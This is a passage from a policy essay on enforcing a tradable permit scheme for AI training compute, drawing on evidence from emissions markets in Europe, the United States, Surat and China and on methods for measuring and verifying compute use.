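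Murphy and Stranlund also asked whether tougher enforcement affected some students more than others. Under fixed limits, it clearly did. When permits were few, moving from the weakest enforcement to the strongest reduced violations by 4.5 units among high earners and 1.9 among low earners. With trading, the same change reduced violations by 3.1 units among high earners and 2.0 among low earners, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the fifteen comparisons of this kind was significant, and they conclude that there is "simply no justification for targeted enforcement".

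That claim is stronger than their results support. The estimated effect was larger for buyers than for sellers in all fifteen comparisons. The estimates come from a single regression, so they are not fifteen separate pieces of evidence, but they are as compatible with a modest benefit from watching buyers as with no benefit. In an AI market, the buyers would probably be the developers expanding fastest, which a regulator might want to watch anyway.

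Halving the chance of an audit while roughly doubling the penalty made no significant difference to how much the students cheated, which also supports the basic formula. However, the students earned about $14 a session on top of a $7 fee, and none faced a penalty large enough for a company to fight in court.

### Enforcement changes the price

Tougher inspections also lead firms to buy more permits to cover themselves, which raises the permit price and makes cheating more attractive. Murphy and Stranlund (2006), in *Direct and market effects of enforcing emissions trading programs*, measured this effect in 27 laboratory sessions. (The average prices match those in the 2007 paper, so the two probably share much of their data.) Stronger enforcement directly reduced each student's violation by 1.66 units, but it also raised the permit price by $2.56, which added back 0.31 units. The price effect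 therefore cancelled about 18% of the direct reduction, compared with the 58% that theory had predicted.

By the same mechanism, a crackdown on a few firms can make the others comply less, because the targeted firms bid up the permit price for everyone. This cannot happen under fixed limits, where one factory's decisions do not affect another's costs. In a market with five AI developers, close supervision of the largest could raise the price substantially. If the permits in the invented example rose from $200 million to $250 million, the probability of detection would have to rise from 20% to 24% for an $800 million fine to deter the other developers.

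One remedy is to tie the fine to the price. If the fine is k times the price, the condition becomes d > p/(kp + p), which simplifies to d > 1/(k + 1) and no longer depends on the price. A fine of four times the price always requires 20% detection, and the 2009 climate bill, which set the fine at twice the price, would always have required one third. Stranlund points out in an earlier theoretical paper that, with such a fine, the regulator also does not need to know what it costs firms to cut their emissions.

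*Tying enforcement to prices in emissions markets* (Stranlund et al., 2019) reports on laboratory markets in which the cost of cutting emissions changed unexpectedly. When the expected penalty was fixed, these shocks led to substantial violations. Tying the chance of an inspection to the average permit price almost eliminated violations, but the amount of inspection then rose and fell with the market. Tying the penalty to the price reduced violations but did not end them, and some participants sold permits at low prices, presumably to bring down the average and weaken the penalty.

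A large AI developer would find that trick easier than a student did, because its own trades might make up much of the market. A minimum fine would limit the damage. Tying inspections to the price avoids unpayable fines, but it needs a regulator that can quickly hire skilled inspectors when prices rise.

### High compliance with few fines

Europe's experience does not fit this arithmetic well. Sigman doubted that firms in the early EU market expected regulators to catch 31% to 43% of violations, especially small ones, yet compliance was high. Britain reported detecting no violations from 2006 to 2008. In Germany, 174 of 1,665 facilities had some kind of violation in 2005, but only 20 did in 2007. In the United States, the sulfur dioxide market produced only 21 penalties for excess emissions in its first ten years.

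The Los Angeles smog market (RECLAIM) did worse, with compliance of 85% to 95% in its early years. Sigman cites research attributing this to higher permit prices relative to the penalties and to less automatic penalties, as the formula would predict. But Stranlund and Dhanda report that the officials in charge blamed a few firms' misunderstanding of the rules, so RECLAIM is not a clean test of the formula.

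The best evidence is Calel and colleagues' comparison of the 31 national regulators that enforced the EU market. It reports official non-compliance of 1.2%, but that figure reflects some leniency by regulators. By law, an installation that surrenders more allowances than it needs loses the extra ones, but regulators often counted them toward the next year. They also sometimes forgave late surrender. Under the legal definition, average non-compliance would have been 4%.

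Estimates of the fines that regulators should have collected vary even more with the definition, from €13 billion under the official one to about €77 billion under the strict legal one. The gap between either figure and the €2.1 billion on record may be smaller than it looks, because some cases were still in court, some fines were not public and some offenders were bankrupt. The version of the study that Calel and colleagues published in *Climate Policy* in 2025 keeps the main figures.

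Countries and years with larger or more certain fines tended to have somewhat fewer violations, but the size and probability of fines together explained only about 12% of the variation. The rank correlation between enforcement and non-compliance looks much stronger, at −0.81, but part of this correlation is built into the data, because Calel and colleagues recorded the probability of enforcement as 100% where a country had full compliance and took no enforcement action.

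Economists call this combination of high compliance and weak enforcement Harrington's paradox. Sigman guessed that firms complied because they feared for their reputations or worried that regulators would later give them fewer free allowances. Calel and colleagues looked for evidence of both. Publicly naming offenders had no more effect on companies listed on a stock exchange than on private ones, or on domestic companies than on foreign ones. Most countries also did not give smaller allocations in the second period to installations that had broken the rules in the first. These tests do not support either explanation, but they cannot rule either out.

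Part of the paradox may come from treating all violations alike. If a factory reports 100 tons and surrenders 90 allowances, the registry shows the gap automatically and the debt carries over to the next year. Regulators told Calel and colleagues that they often worked with firms to obtain the missing allowances and avoided legal battles over fines. A factory that openly fell short could therefore expect only to delay surrendering the other 10 allowances, and even a small chance of a fine may make that unattractive. If the factory instead emits 100 tons but reports 90, the registry shows no gap and the regulator does not know that more allowances are owed.

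The evidence on false reports is indirect. In many sets of figures, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Invented figures often depart from it. Emissions figures reported in the EU market fit the pattern well overall, with 29.5% beginning with 1. The fit was worse among installations that were short of allowances, which had the most to gain from under-reporting.

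Calel and colleagues suggest that some small installations responded to a higher fine in 2008 by replacing open violations with hidden ones. The fine for missing allowances rose that year from €40 to €100 a ton. Official non-compliance barely changed, but small installations' reports moved slightly further from Benford's law, while large installations' reports moved closer to it. Small installations also faced looser measurement rules. However, allowances became scarcer that year too, and the method cannot identify any particular cheat.

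If that interpretation is right, a large fine for being short of permits can do harm when measurement is weak, because a developer that knows it will be short may falsify its compute records rather than admit it. The law should therefore punish a false report much more severely than an honest shortfall. Across the EU, the maximum fine for misreporting ranged from zero to €15 million.

Plentiful allowances also helped, as installations emitted only 94.6% of what the available allowances and foreign credits could cover from 2005 to 2020. Calel and colleagues warn that the cooperative approach may stop working as caps tighten and compliance becomes more expensive. If the allowance price rose to €80 while the fine stayed at €100, the required detection rate would be 44%, compared with 15% at the average price of 2008–09. A cap on compute would be pointless unless it stopped developers from doing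 something they wanted to do, so an AI regulator should not count on the conditions that kept European firms compliant.

### A market with few developers

The EU market covers more than 12,000 sources of emissions. A scheme for high-stakes training might cover a dozen companies or fewer, and a regulator could afford to inspect all of them every year or even keep staff at each. Random audits and choosing whom to inspect would then matter much less.

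An audit does not always catch a violation, so the detection probability is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the violation and leads to punishment. If the regulator audits every developer but finds and punishes only 30% of hidden runs, the fine in the $200 million example still has to exceed $467 million. Auditing every registered developer would also miss any developer that never registered.

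The small number of firms would also make it a poor market. Weisbach lists five conditions under which trading suits a problem:

- The harm is the same wherever it comes from.
- The regulator can measure what it is trading.
- Firms differ in what it costs them to comply.
- There are enough traders for a deep market.
- There are no serious moral objections or market failures.

Carbon dioxide does well on all of them. Compute permits would fail on depth, since a few large buyers could set the price.

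Price manipulation has been a concern even in Europe. Free allocation left a large share of the allowances with a few big companies, and many small companies hardly traded. Calel and colleagues cite research showing that the holdings of large power companies were consistent with deliberate price manipulation. No competition authority brought a case, and it was unclear which one had the power to.

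Manipulation affects compliance as well as prices. Chávez and Stranlund (2003) cite earlier work which found that one firm's power to move the permit price is likely to affect whether every other firm complies. The number of permits that firm receives at the start then matters too. Murphy and Stranlund acknowledge that in such a market, compliance can depend on a firm's own circumstances. The theoretical case for treating all firms alike therefore does not carry over to a market with a handful of AI developers.

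Suppose a leading developer buys up spare permits to keep a rival from training a competing model. The rival's run would earn it $1 billion after all costs except permits. If the rival could buy permits for $200 million, cheating would save it that amount, and with a 20% chance of detection, a total penalty of $1 billion would deter it ($800 million in fines plus $200 million for the missing permits). If nobody will sell, cheating gains it the whole $1 billion, and the total penalty has to be $5 billion. The regulator could limit how many permits one company may hold or keep some in reserve to sell to newcomers, but it would then have to manage the permit market as well as enforce the overall limit.

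### When one violation is too many

An emissions market can tolerate some cheating. If 1% of factories each emit a few tons too many, the harm to the climate is small, and factories with unused allowances may more than offset it. The EU met its overall target even though some installations broke the rules every year.

Whether the same tolerance makes sense for compute depends on what the permits are for. Bornstein and Bedi mainly want to reduce wasted energy. In their scheme, a company that ran 1% too much inference would do roughly 1% too much harm, so enforcement as imperfect as Europe's might be good enough. Christoph's permits are meant to restrain training runs that could produce dangerous models, and almost all of the harm may come from one run.

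Suppose developers carry out 50 high-stakes runs a year and each has a 98.8% chance of complying, the same as an installation in the EU market. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one breaks the rules is about 45%. Most such violations would probably be harmless, such as a developer miscounting its compute, but the regulator could not rely on a high average compliance rate to rule out a harmful one.

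Weisbach describes a similar problem with toxic chemicals. Suppose a chemical is safe up to 50 units in any one place. If two plants have permits for 50 units each and trade, one may end up emitting 75 and the other 25. The total is still 100, but people near the first plant are no longer safe. Weisbach calls these concentrations hot spots. Trading in hazardous air pollutants or hazardous waste would probably create them, and these are two of the few areas of American environmental law that do not use trading.

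Where harm varies in this way, inspectors again have a reason to target particular firms. Murphy and Stranlund note that if pollution does not mix evenly, a regulator may want to concentrate on the firms that do the most damage. An AI regulator could likewise concentrate on the developers with the largest clusters of chips, even if every developer gained equally from each permit it failed to buy.

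The make-good rule is also much weaker here. A power company that emits too much carbon dioxide this year can surrender extra allowances next year, and the climate ends up in nearly the same state. If a developer surrenders its missing permits after a training run, the model still exists. A court could order the developer to delete it, but someone may have copied it by then. To prevent the harm, the regulator would have to discover the run before it finished, whereas accounts in the EU market are checked once a year.

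## How successful programs measured what they traded

A fine for hidden emissions deters firms only if the regulator can find out what they emitted. In the EU carbon market, the regulator learns this from the firm's own annual report, which a verifier has approved. The American sulfur dioxide market, the Acid Rain Program, relies mainly on instruments in the smokestack. The law that created it requires power plants to measure and record their emissions continuously. According to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), accurate measurement keeps the value of allowances consistent and ensures that the expected emissions cuts happen.

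Occasional inspections would not have been enough. If a rule limits the concentration of sulfur dioxide in a plant's smoke, an inspector can test for it in an afternoon. But an allowance covers one ton of the plant's total emissions for the year, so the plant could emit without using allowances during any hour that nobody measured.

### A meter in the smokestack

The rules cover power plants that burn fossil fuels and serve a generator of more than 25 megawatts. According to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), the owner first registers each unit and names a representative, who takes responsibility for the truth of the data. The owner then submits a monitoring plan, tests the equipment and applies for certification. EPA has 120 days to review the results, and the plant can report data in the meantime.

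A coal-burning unit normally needs one instrument to measure the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the stack and another to measure how fast the gas is flowing. Multiplying the two readings, with a constant to convert the units, gives the emissions for each hour. An error in either instrument therefore changes the number of allowances the plant owes. Suppose a plant emits 10,000 tons a year and its flow monitor reads 5% low. It reports 9,500 tons and saves 500 allowances, worth $190,000 at the average price in 2008, even if its sulfur dioxide monitor is accurate.

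Plants have to test the instruments repeatedly:

- Every day, the operator checks the monitors against known reference values. A sulfur dioxide monitor normally has to be within 5% of its full measuring range.
- In most quarters, the operator checks that the gas monitors are accurate across their range. Software also compares the flow of gas with the amount of power that the unit produced.
- Once or twice a year, testers measure the same gas with an official reference method and compare the results with the monitor's.

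If the monitor differs from the reference method by 7.5% or less, the plant can usually wait a year for the next comparison. Otherwise it has to repeat the comparison after about six months of operation. The longer interval rewards plants for buying and maintaining good equipment. If a monitor reads systematically low, the plant must also multiply its later readings by a correction factor.

The comparison with power output makes large frauds harder, because a plant that understates its gas flow also needs a plausible explanation for the electricity it generated. But the check is fairly loose, since a large unit's average ratio of flow to output can differ from the reference by 10% or 15%, depending on whether the plant has already corrected the flow data. A small, steady bias could pass, so the independent reference test matters more.

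The program gives companies some choice over how they measure emissions, though much less than over how they cut them. Units that burn oil or gas can measure their fuel use and analyse fuel samples, and very small emitters can use standard emission rates. A plant can also propose its own system, but it must prove that the alternative is as precise, reliable, accessible and prompt as a certified monitor. EPA has approved relatively few of these systems.

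### What happens when the meter stops

Plants must report emissions for every hour they run, including start-ups, shutdowns and breakdowns. If a monitor fails a test, the plant cannot use its readings until the problem is fixed. If the plant misses a test, it cannot use readings taken after the deadline and any grace period. In either case, the plant must use an approved backup monitor, take measurements by the reference method or fill the gap with a substitute value.

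The value that regulators substitute for missing readings affects whether a plant gains by switching off its monitor. Suppose a plant emits one ton an hour with its pollution controls running and four tons without them. It turns off both the controls and the monitor for 10 hours. If the rules fill the gap with the usual one ton an hour, the plant reports 10 tons instead of 40 and saves 30 allowances. If the rules use four tons an hour, it saves nothing. If they use five, it needs 10 more allowances than if it had reported its actual emissions.

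The American rules on missing data become harsher in stages, so a brief failure of a well-maintained monitor costs the plant little. In EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021), the substitute values most likely to overstate emissions made up no more than 0.2% of the data on sulfur dioxide concentrations and 0.5% of the data on gas flow. The harshest rules therefore rarely applied. The threat of them may have encouraged plants to keep their monitors working, but the figures would look much the same if the equipment were simply reliable.

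### From hourly readings to surrendered allowances

Plants send their data to EPA electronically, and the agency uses software to check the reports and choose plants for field audits. Inspectors can ask for a plant's written testing procedures, maintenance logs and records of every adjustment to the monitors. Plants also have to give the state and EPA's regional office at least 21 days' notice of a reference test so that officials can watch, unless those offices waive the requirement.

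At the end of the year, EPA compares each unit's total emissions with its allowances, and any shortfall automatically triggers the fine and the make-good rule. The 21 penalties in the program's first ten years are stronger evidence of real compliance than Europe's low rate of official violations, because the emissions figures came mostly from tested instruments. The penalty count still leaves out any fraud that passed every test.

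This system was expensive. Sigman cites an estimate by the economist A. Denny Ellerman and colleagues that private monitoring costs were 7% of the total cost of complying. She thinks regulators could probably have calculated sulfur dioxide emissions adequately without continuous monitors. Ellerman and colleagues saw two advantages in the more expensive system. It separated measuring emissions from reducing them, and it helped persuade sceptics that a permit market could work.

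Measuring carbon dioxide can be much cheaper, because the carbon in the fuel largely determines how much a plant emits. A survey of Irish firms in the first period of the EU market put the cost of monitoring, reporting and verification at about €0.04 a ton, roughly 0.2% of the average allowance price at the time. But the cost per ton tends to be lower at large sites, and firms still spent an average of €25,000 a year. Regulators can save small firms money by relaxing the rules for them, but the signs of false reporting that Calel and colleagues found were concentrated among small installations with less strict monitoring.

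### A market built around new monitors in Surat

The American program began with a capable regulator and large power companies. Surat, an industrial city of about 7 million people in the Indian state of Gujarat, was a harder place to try a market. Before the market began, plants there had to install pollution-control equipment and keep the concentration of particulates (fine dust and soot) below a limit. Every plant in the study had some equipment, but about 30% exceeded the limit. Inspectors visited occasionally and took half-hour samples.

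In 2019, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board started the world's first market in particulate emissions. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that tested it. The board ordered 318 large coal-burning plants, most of them in the textile industry, to install continuous monitors. The researchers then randomly assigned 162 of the plants to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules. Because both groups had monitors, the researchers could compare their emissions directly.

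Each permit covered one kilogram of particulates. The board gave away 80% of the permits, in proportion to the capacity of each plant's boilers and heaters, and offered the rest at auction. Plants could then trade them every week. Permits expired at the end of a compliance period of roughly four to six weeks, after which plants had one more week to buy any they were missing. The rules limited how many permits each plant could hold, to stop a few plants from cornering the market.

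Plants also had to pay a deposit before trading began, which was 200,000 rupees for most of them. If a plant fell short, the board deducted a fine of 200 rupees per missing kilogram from the deposit, and the plant had to top it up. Permits sold for between 5 and 16 rupees, so cheating would have been worthwhile only if a plant expected a less than one-in-ten chance of paying the fine.

Two plants held too few permits in the first period. One emitted 3,928 kilograms with permits for 3,456, paid its fine and replenished its deposit. The other emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456 and had not paid the deposit. The board ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying a deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

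### Charging for missing data

The Surat market had its own rule for filling gaps, based on how much of a week's data the board had received:

| Data received in the week | Emissions assumed for the missing time |
|---|---|
| More than 95% | The plant's average for the compliance period |
| 80–95% | The plant's 75th percentile for the period |
| 50–80% | The plant's 90th percentile for the period |
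| 1–50% | The plant's 90th percentile, also using the previous three months |
| Less than 1% | 8.08 kilograms an hour |

The 90th percentile is the level that the plant's emissions exceeded only 10% of the time. Under the rule in the last row, the harshest, a plant that sent no data for 30 days would need permits for about 5,800 kilograms, although average emissions were around 1,000 kilograms a month.

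The first row leaves a loophole. A plant could lose about eight of a week's 168 hours of data and have them counted at only its average rate. If it switched off its filters during those hours, it could hide some of the extra dust. Closing the loophole would mean penalising plants for every brief power cut or internet failure, which they could not control.

The rule for missing data could also overcharge plants. When the market restarted in December 2020 after a long pandemic lockdown, many plants were still closed and sending no data, but the rule charged them as if they were polluting heavily. They appealed, and the board gave them enough extra permits to cover the emissions they had been charged for but hadn't produced. Without those permits, 37 plants would have been out of compliance in that period. Even with such a mechanical formula, officials had to be able to check whether a plant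 was really closed.

Plants in the market reported data more reliably than the control plants outside it, as one would expect when missing data cost them money. By the end, the control plants' average weekly reporting had also risen above 85%.

### Cleaner air at a lower cost

Plants in the market held enough permits for their emissions 99% of the time (97% without the extra permits for closed plants). Before the market began, 66% of the same plants met the concentration limit. These percentages measure compliance with different rules, so the emissions themselves are better evidence.

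Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the market reduced particulate emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the control group. Their estimates range from 0.18 to 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 16% to 27%. The higher estimates come from filling in missing months. Control plants more often failed to report, but the result does not depend heavily on this. The effect would be much smaller only if treated plants had polluted at a far higher rate than control plants when their monitors were off.

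Tampering is more troubling than missing data. A plant in the market saved money if its monitor read too low, while a control plant gained little from a false reading, so undetected tampering would look like a cut in emissions. Calibrating monitors against samples taken by hand makes this less likely, though a plant might behave better on the day of the test.

The researchers used 8,433 offers to buy or sell permits to estimate what it costs plants to cut emissions. They reasoned that a plant will sell a permit only if the price at least covers the cost of cutting another kilogram, and will buy one only if cutting would cost more than the permit. In one of their examples, two plants each start at 1,090 kilograms of emissions and the permit price is 11.25 rupees. The first plant can cut emissions cheaply, so it cuts them to 366 kilograms and sells 724 permits. The second buys those permits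 and emits 1,814 kilograms. Total emissions stay the same, while the first plant gains 2,533 rupees and the second gains 1,279.

Trading reduced the running costs of pollution control by 11% for the same total emissions, according to an estimate that fitted a cost curve for each plant and repeated this calculation across the market. The estimate assumes that plants try to minimise their costs and cannot influence the permit price. Both assumptions are more plausible in a market with over 150 plants than in one with a few AI developers.

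The savings on pollution control did not cover the cost of the monitors. Each monitor cost about $5,000 a year, while a plant that switched to the market and cut its emissions by 30% would save only about $650 a year. Extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel would therefore cost them about $3.9 million a year after these savings. Greenstone and colleagues still judge this a bargain, because they value the longer lives from cleaner air at no less than 25 times the cost. The financial case for good measurement in Surat depends on how much harm the pollution was doing, and very little on the gains from trade.

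### Trading or better enforcement?

Plants in the market differed from the control group in three ways. They could trade, the board regulated their total emissions instead of the concentration on one day, and they faced automatic fines set in advance. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of trading from the effects of the other two changes. A group with continuous monitors, automatic fines and fixed limits that plants could not trade might have complied just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

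Greenstone and colleagues attribute the high compliance to enforcement. They believe the board's early fines convinced plants that it would punish violations immediately, and that fines in proportion to the shortfall made this threat credible. Under the old rules, the board could use penalties as drastic as closing a plant, but these were costly to impose, rare and unpredictable, so plants with routine violations had little to fear.

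The control group also had continuous monitors, but Indian law let the board punish a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person. Officials could use the monitors' readings only to decide where to send an inspector. Records of computing that an AI regulator could read but not use to impose a fine would have the same weakness.

An earlier trial, which staggered the installation of monitors at random, found no statistically significant effect from the monitors alone. It estimated a 6% reduction in particulate concentrations, with a margin of error from a reduction of about 21% to an increase of about 13%. The researchers say that monitors by themselves had no effect, which is a little too strong, because some plants may have cut their emissions knowing that they were being watched. But the trial does make it unlikely that monitors alone explain the larger reductions estimated for the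 market.

Trading may still have helped enforcement indirectly. A plant that unexpectedly emits too much under a fixed limit has already broken the law, and officials may hesitate to punish it harshly. In Surat, such a plant had a week to buy permits at a modest price, which makes it easier to defend an automatic fine for plants that fail to buy them. I think this plausibly explains why officials were willing to enforce the rules, though the experiment did not test it.

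### Weaker measurement in Santiago, Los Angeles and China

Santiago, Chile, tried a particulate market before Surat did, but regulators could not measure emissions well enough at the time. They instead regulated each boiler's capacity, which was easy to check but a poor guide to pollution. Greenstone and colleagues explain that this removed the cheapest ways to comply, because a plant earned nothing for running a filter or changing its fuel. Capacity became an even poorer guide when natural gas prices fell and many plants switched to gas, and the market eventually disbanded.

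RECLAIM, the Los Angeles smog market, had lower early compliance than the American sulfur dioxide program. Greenstone and colleagues quote a 2012 study by Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, which found that RECLAIM's effect on emissions was still controversial after 15 years of evaluations. Researchers could not agree on what the same plants would have emitted under the old rules. Better monitors could not have settled this, because a monitor records only what a plant actually emits. Surat's control group came much closer to showing what plants would have emitted without a market.

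In China's national carbon market, power plants generally calculated their emissions from the coal they burned. The calculation depended partly on the coal's carbon content, which laboratories measured by testing samples. A plant without valid tests had to use a default value that officials had deliberately set high. In March 2022, the environment ministry exposed consulting and testing firms that had helped plants tamper with coal samples and forge laboratory reports.

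Suppose a plant emits 1 million tons, and using the default carbon content would raise its reported emissions to 1.25 million. A forged test with the correct carbon content saves the plant 250,000 allowances, worth 12.5 million yuan at 50 yuan each. If the forger also understates the carbon content by 5%, the plant saves another 50,000 allowances, or 2.5 million yuan. Only the understatement hides real emissions, but a regulator who discovers that the test is fake can't tell what the true figure was.

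The Chinese default worked on the same principle as the missing-data rules in Surat and the United States. An unfavorable default value gives a plant a reason to supply data, but it also increases the reward for inventing them, so the rule needs a way to check that the data are genuine. American testers can compare a monitor with a second measurement of the same gas, but a coal sample can be swapped before it reaches the laboratory.

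China's cabinet, the State Council, responded with regulations that took effect in May 2024. A company that falsifies its emissions report or breaks the rules for preparing samples can lose its illegal gains and pay a fine of five to ten times their value. In 2025, the government extended the market beyond power plants to steel, cement and aluminium, so officials must now check more kinds of materials and industrial processes.

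### What the state had to supply

Private companies did much of the practical work in these markets. In Surat, a subsidiary of a commodity exchange ran the trading platform, and private suppliers installed and maintained the monitors. American power companies bought their own equipment and carried out the daily tests. Governments therefore needed few staff. Roughly 100 people could run the American sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide markets because they did not have to measure every smokestack themselves.

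That division of labor depended on the state's power to compel plants. Few plants would have volunteered for a monitor that could cost them money, and a private exchange could not have closed the Surat plant that refused to pay its deposit. The state also had to decide which readings counted, what to assume when readings were missing and how a company could appeal. If each plant had negotiated its own rules, tons reported by different plants would not have been comparable.

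Preparing all this took far longer than setting up the trading. Greenstone and colleagues proposed the idea to Indian regulators in 2010, when the country had no technical standards for continuous monitors. A national panel drafted them in 2013, and Gujarat then had to test the equipment on a large scale and help create an industry to service it. The state formally established the market only in June 2019. Even then, the board delayed the first real compliance period by two weeks so that plants could finish calibrating their monitors.

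Surat's regulator also had help that most others would lack. The researchers who evaluated the market had worked with the board for a decade, helped write the rules and sat on the committee that supervised the market. Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) warns that other states may struggle to copy the model because their pollution boards have too little capacity. Ganesan, a sceptic quoted in *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, thought it might take years for cap-and-trade to make a noticeable difference in India.

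There are some encouraging early signs. Gujarat brought Surat's control-group plants into the market in September 2022 and opened a second particulate market in Ahmedabad a year later, while neighboring Maharashtra began to develop one for sulfur dioxide. But Gujarat already had officials who knew how to run such a market, and some of the same researchers are advising Maharashtra. A state without experienced officials or those advisers would be a better test of whether a weak regulator can build a reliable market.

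## Whether computing power can be measured well enough

Christoph's comparison between compute and smokestack emissions depends on compute being "metered, logged and billed". *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI models in use, found that major vendors already log the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in every query and its response.

However, permits would cover FLOP, so someone would have to convert the billed hours or tokens into FLOP. The logs belong to the companies that would owe the permits, or to their suppliers, and data centers do not yet have an equivalent of the independent test that American smokestack monitors must pass.

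Existing AI rules can work with a rough measure of training compute, because a regulator enforcing a threshold only has to know which side of it a model falls on. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required reports above 10^26 until President Trump revoked it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they argue that the exact method is not critical because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold, but a permit market needs more precision because a 10% error costs somebody money whether or not the model is near a threshold.

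### Two ways to count a run

One method starts from the model. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training data, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to correct the parameters. That makes six operations, so

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case the formula needs the smaller number.)

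The other method starts from the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula

FLOP = peak speed × utilization × running time × number of chips.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer trains the same model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100. The run lasts 4 million seconds, or about 46 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 2 × 10^26 operations. At 45% utilization, they perform 9 × 10^25, which matches the first method.

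Now suppose that one permit covers 10^23 FLOP and costs $250,000. The developer owes 900 permits, worth $225 million. If it reports a utilization of 40% instead of 45%, it owes only 800 and saves $25 million without hiding any chips or hours. That is an error of 11%. By comparison, a smokestack monitor in the United States must be retested sooner if its error exceeds 7.5%.

A regulator could catch this by comparing the two methods, since the model's size and data still imply 9 × 10^25. To make the figures agree, the developer would also have to claim that it used 13.3 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. A cloud provider can confirm the number of chips and hours, but it may never see the training data, so the comparison works only if inspectors can examine the developer's training records.

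Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default utilization when nobody can measure the real one. If the default is 40%, the developer in the example can legally save its $25 million by not measuring. If it is 60%, the developer would owe 1,200 permits without a measurement, so it has a good reason to produce one, but also a reason to forge one, as some Chinese power plants did with their coal tests.

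The word "operation" needs a definition because a chip can perform more operations a second on less precise numbers. Nvidia's older A100 chip, for example, can perform 312 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. US export rules multiply the speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits to get a figure called total processing performance (TPP), which is 4,992 in both cases. A permit scheme would need a similar conversion. Otherwise, developers who switched to 8-bit numbers would need more permits for the same amount of time on the chip.

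### Which work belongs to which model

Unlike a smokestack, which belongs to one plant and stays in place, a training run can move between sites partway through. It may also use one company's chips to build another company's model in a third country. The regulator therefore has to decide which computing to add together before calculating a total.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The EU counts compute cumulatively, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler opposed this in 2024, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but developers have since put much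 more compute into later stages of training. Permits would also encourage developers to move work into any exempt stage, so the EU's broader count is the better model for a market.

Developers could also exploit a threshold by splitting runs. Suppose the scheme exempts runs below 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer in the example stops halfway, saves the model and begins a new run from the saved copy. Each run uses 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer owes no permits instead of 900. The scheme can prevent this by counting computing power per model rather than per run, so that each new run starts with the total of the model it builds on. The second run would then end at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

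Counting computing power gets harder when a developer builds on a model that someone else has published. If the developer must count all the computing power used to train the original model, a small university project could owe hundreds of permits for work it never did. If the developer doesn't have to count any of it, a large developer could avoid needing permits for the first half of its training by having a friendly company do it. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, a model that received more than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would have counted as a separate regulated model.

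A developer might spread its work across several cloud companies so that each sees only a small customer. Avellar and Grunewald think cloud companies would need to share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. They would also have to find out who owns each customer, because two apparently unrelated companies may have the same parent.

### Telling training from inference

If permits cover only training or only inference, the regulator also has to catch developers who mislabel one as the other. Some recent experiments suggest that an outside meter could detect this mislabeling.

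Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm that training produces in a data center's electricity use as thousands of chips repeat the same cycle together. On simulated power data, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs declared as inference, with a 1% false alarm rate. Of the eight ways they tried to hide the rhythm, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. A developer would rarely pay that much to avoid buying permits, unless permits cost more than the compute itself or the developer could not buy them.

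*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on real hardware that measures the current flowing into a chip. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate each monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year that somebody would have to investigate. The monitor also has to learn from recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recordings, the monitor may treat training as normal from then on, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording.

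Both studies compared training mainly with inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. They are also a poor way to count FLOP. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computation an operator could have done. A power meter might therefore show that a developer had lied about its activity, but calculating how many permits the developer owed would still depend largely on its logs.

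### Chips that nobody reports

A regulator can only count the operations of chips it knows about. In principle, it could work out how many chips are missing by comparing the number manufacturers have sold with the number owners have registered or scrapped. The United States has been trying to keep track of advanced chips since it restricted their export to China in 2022, with discouraging results.

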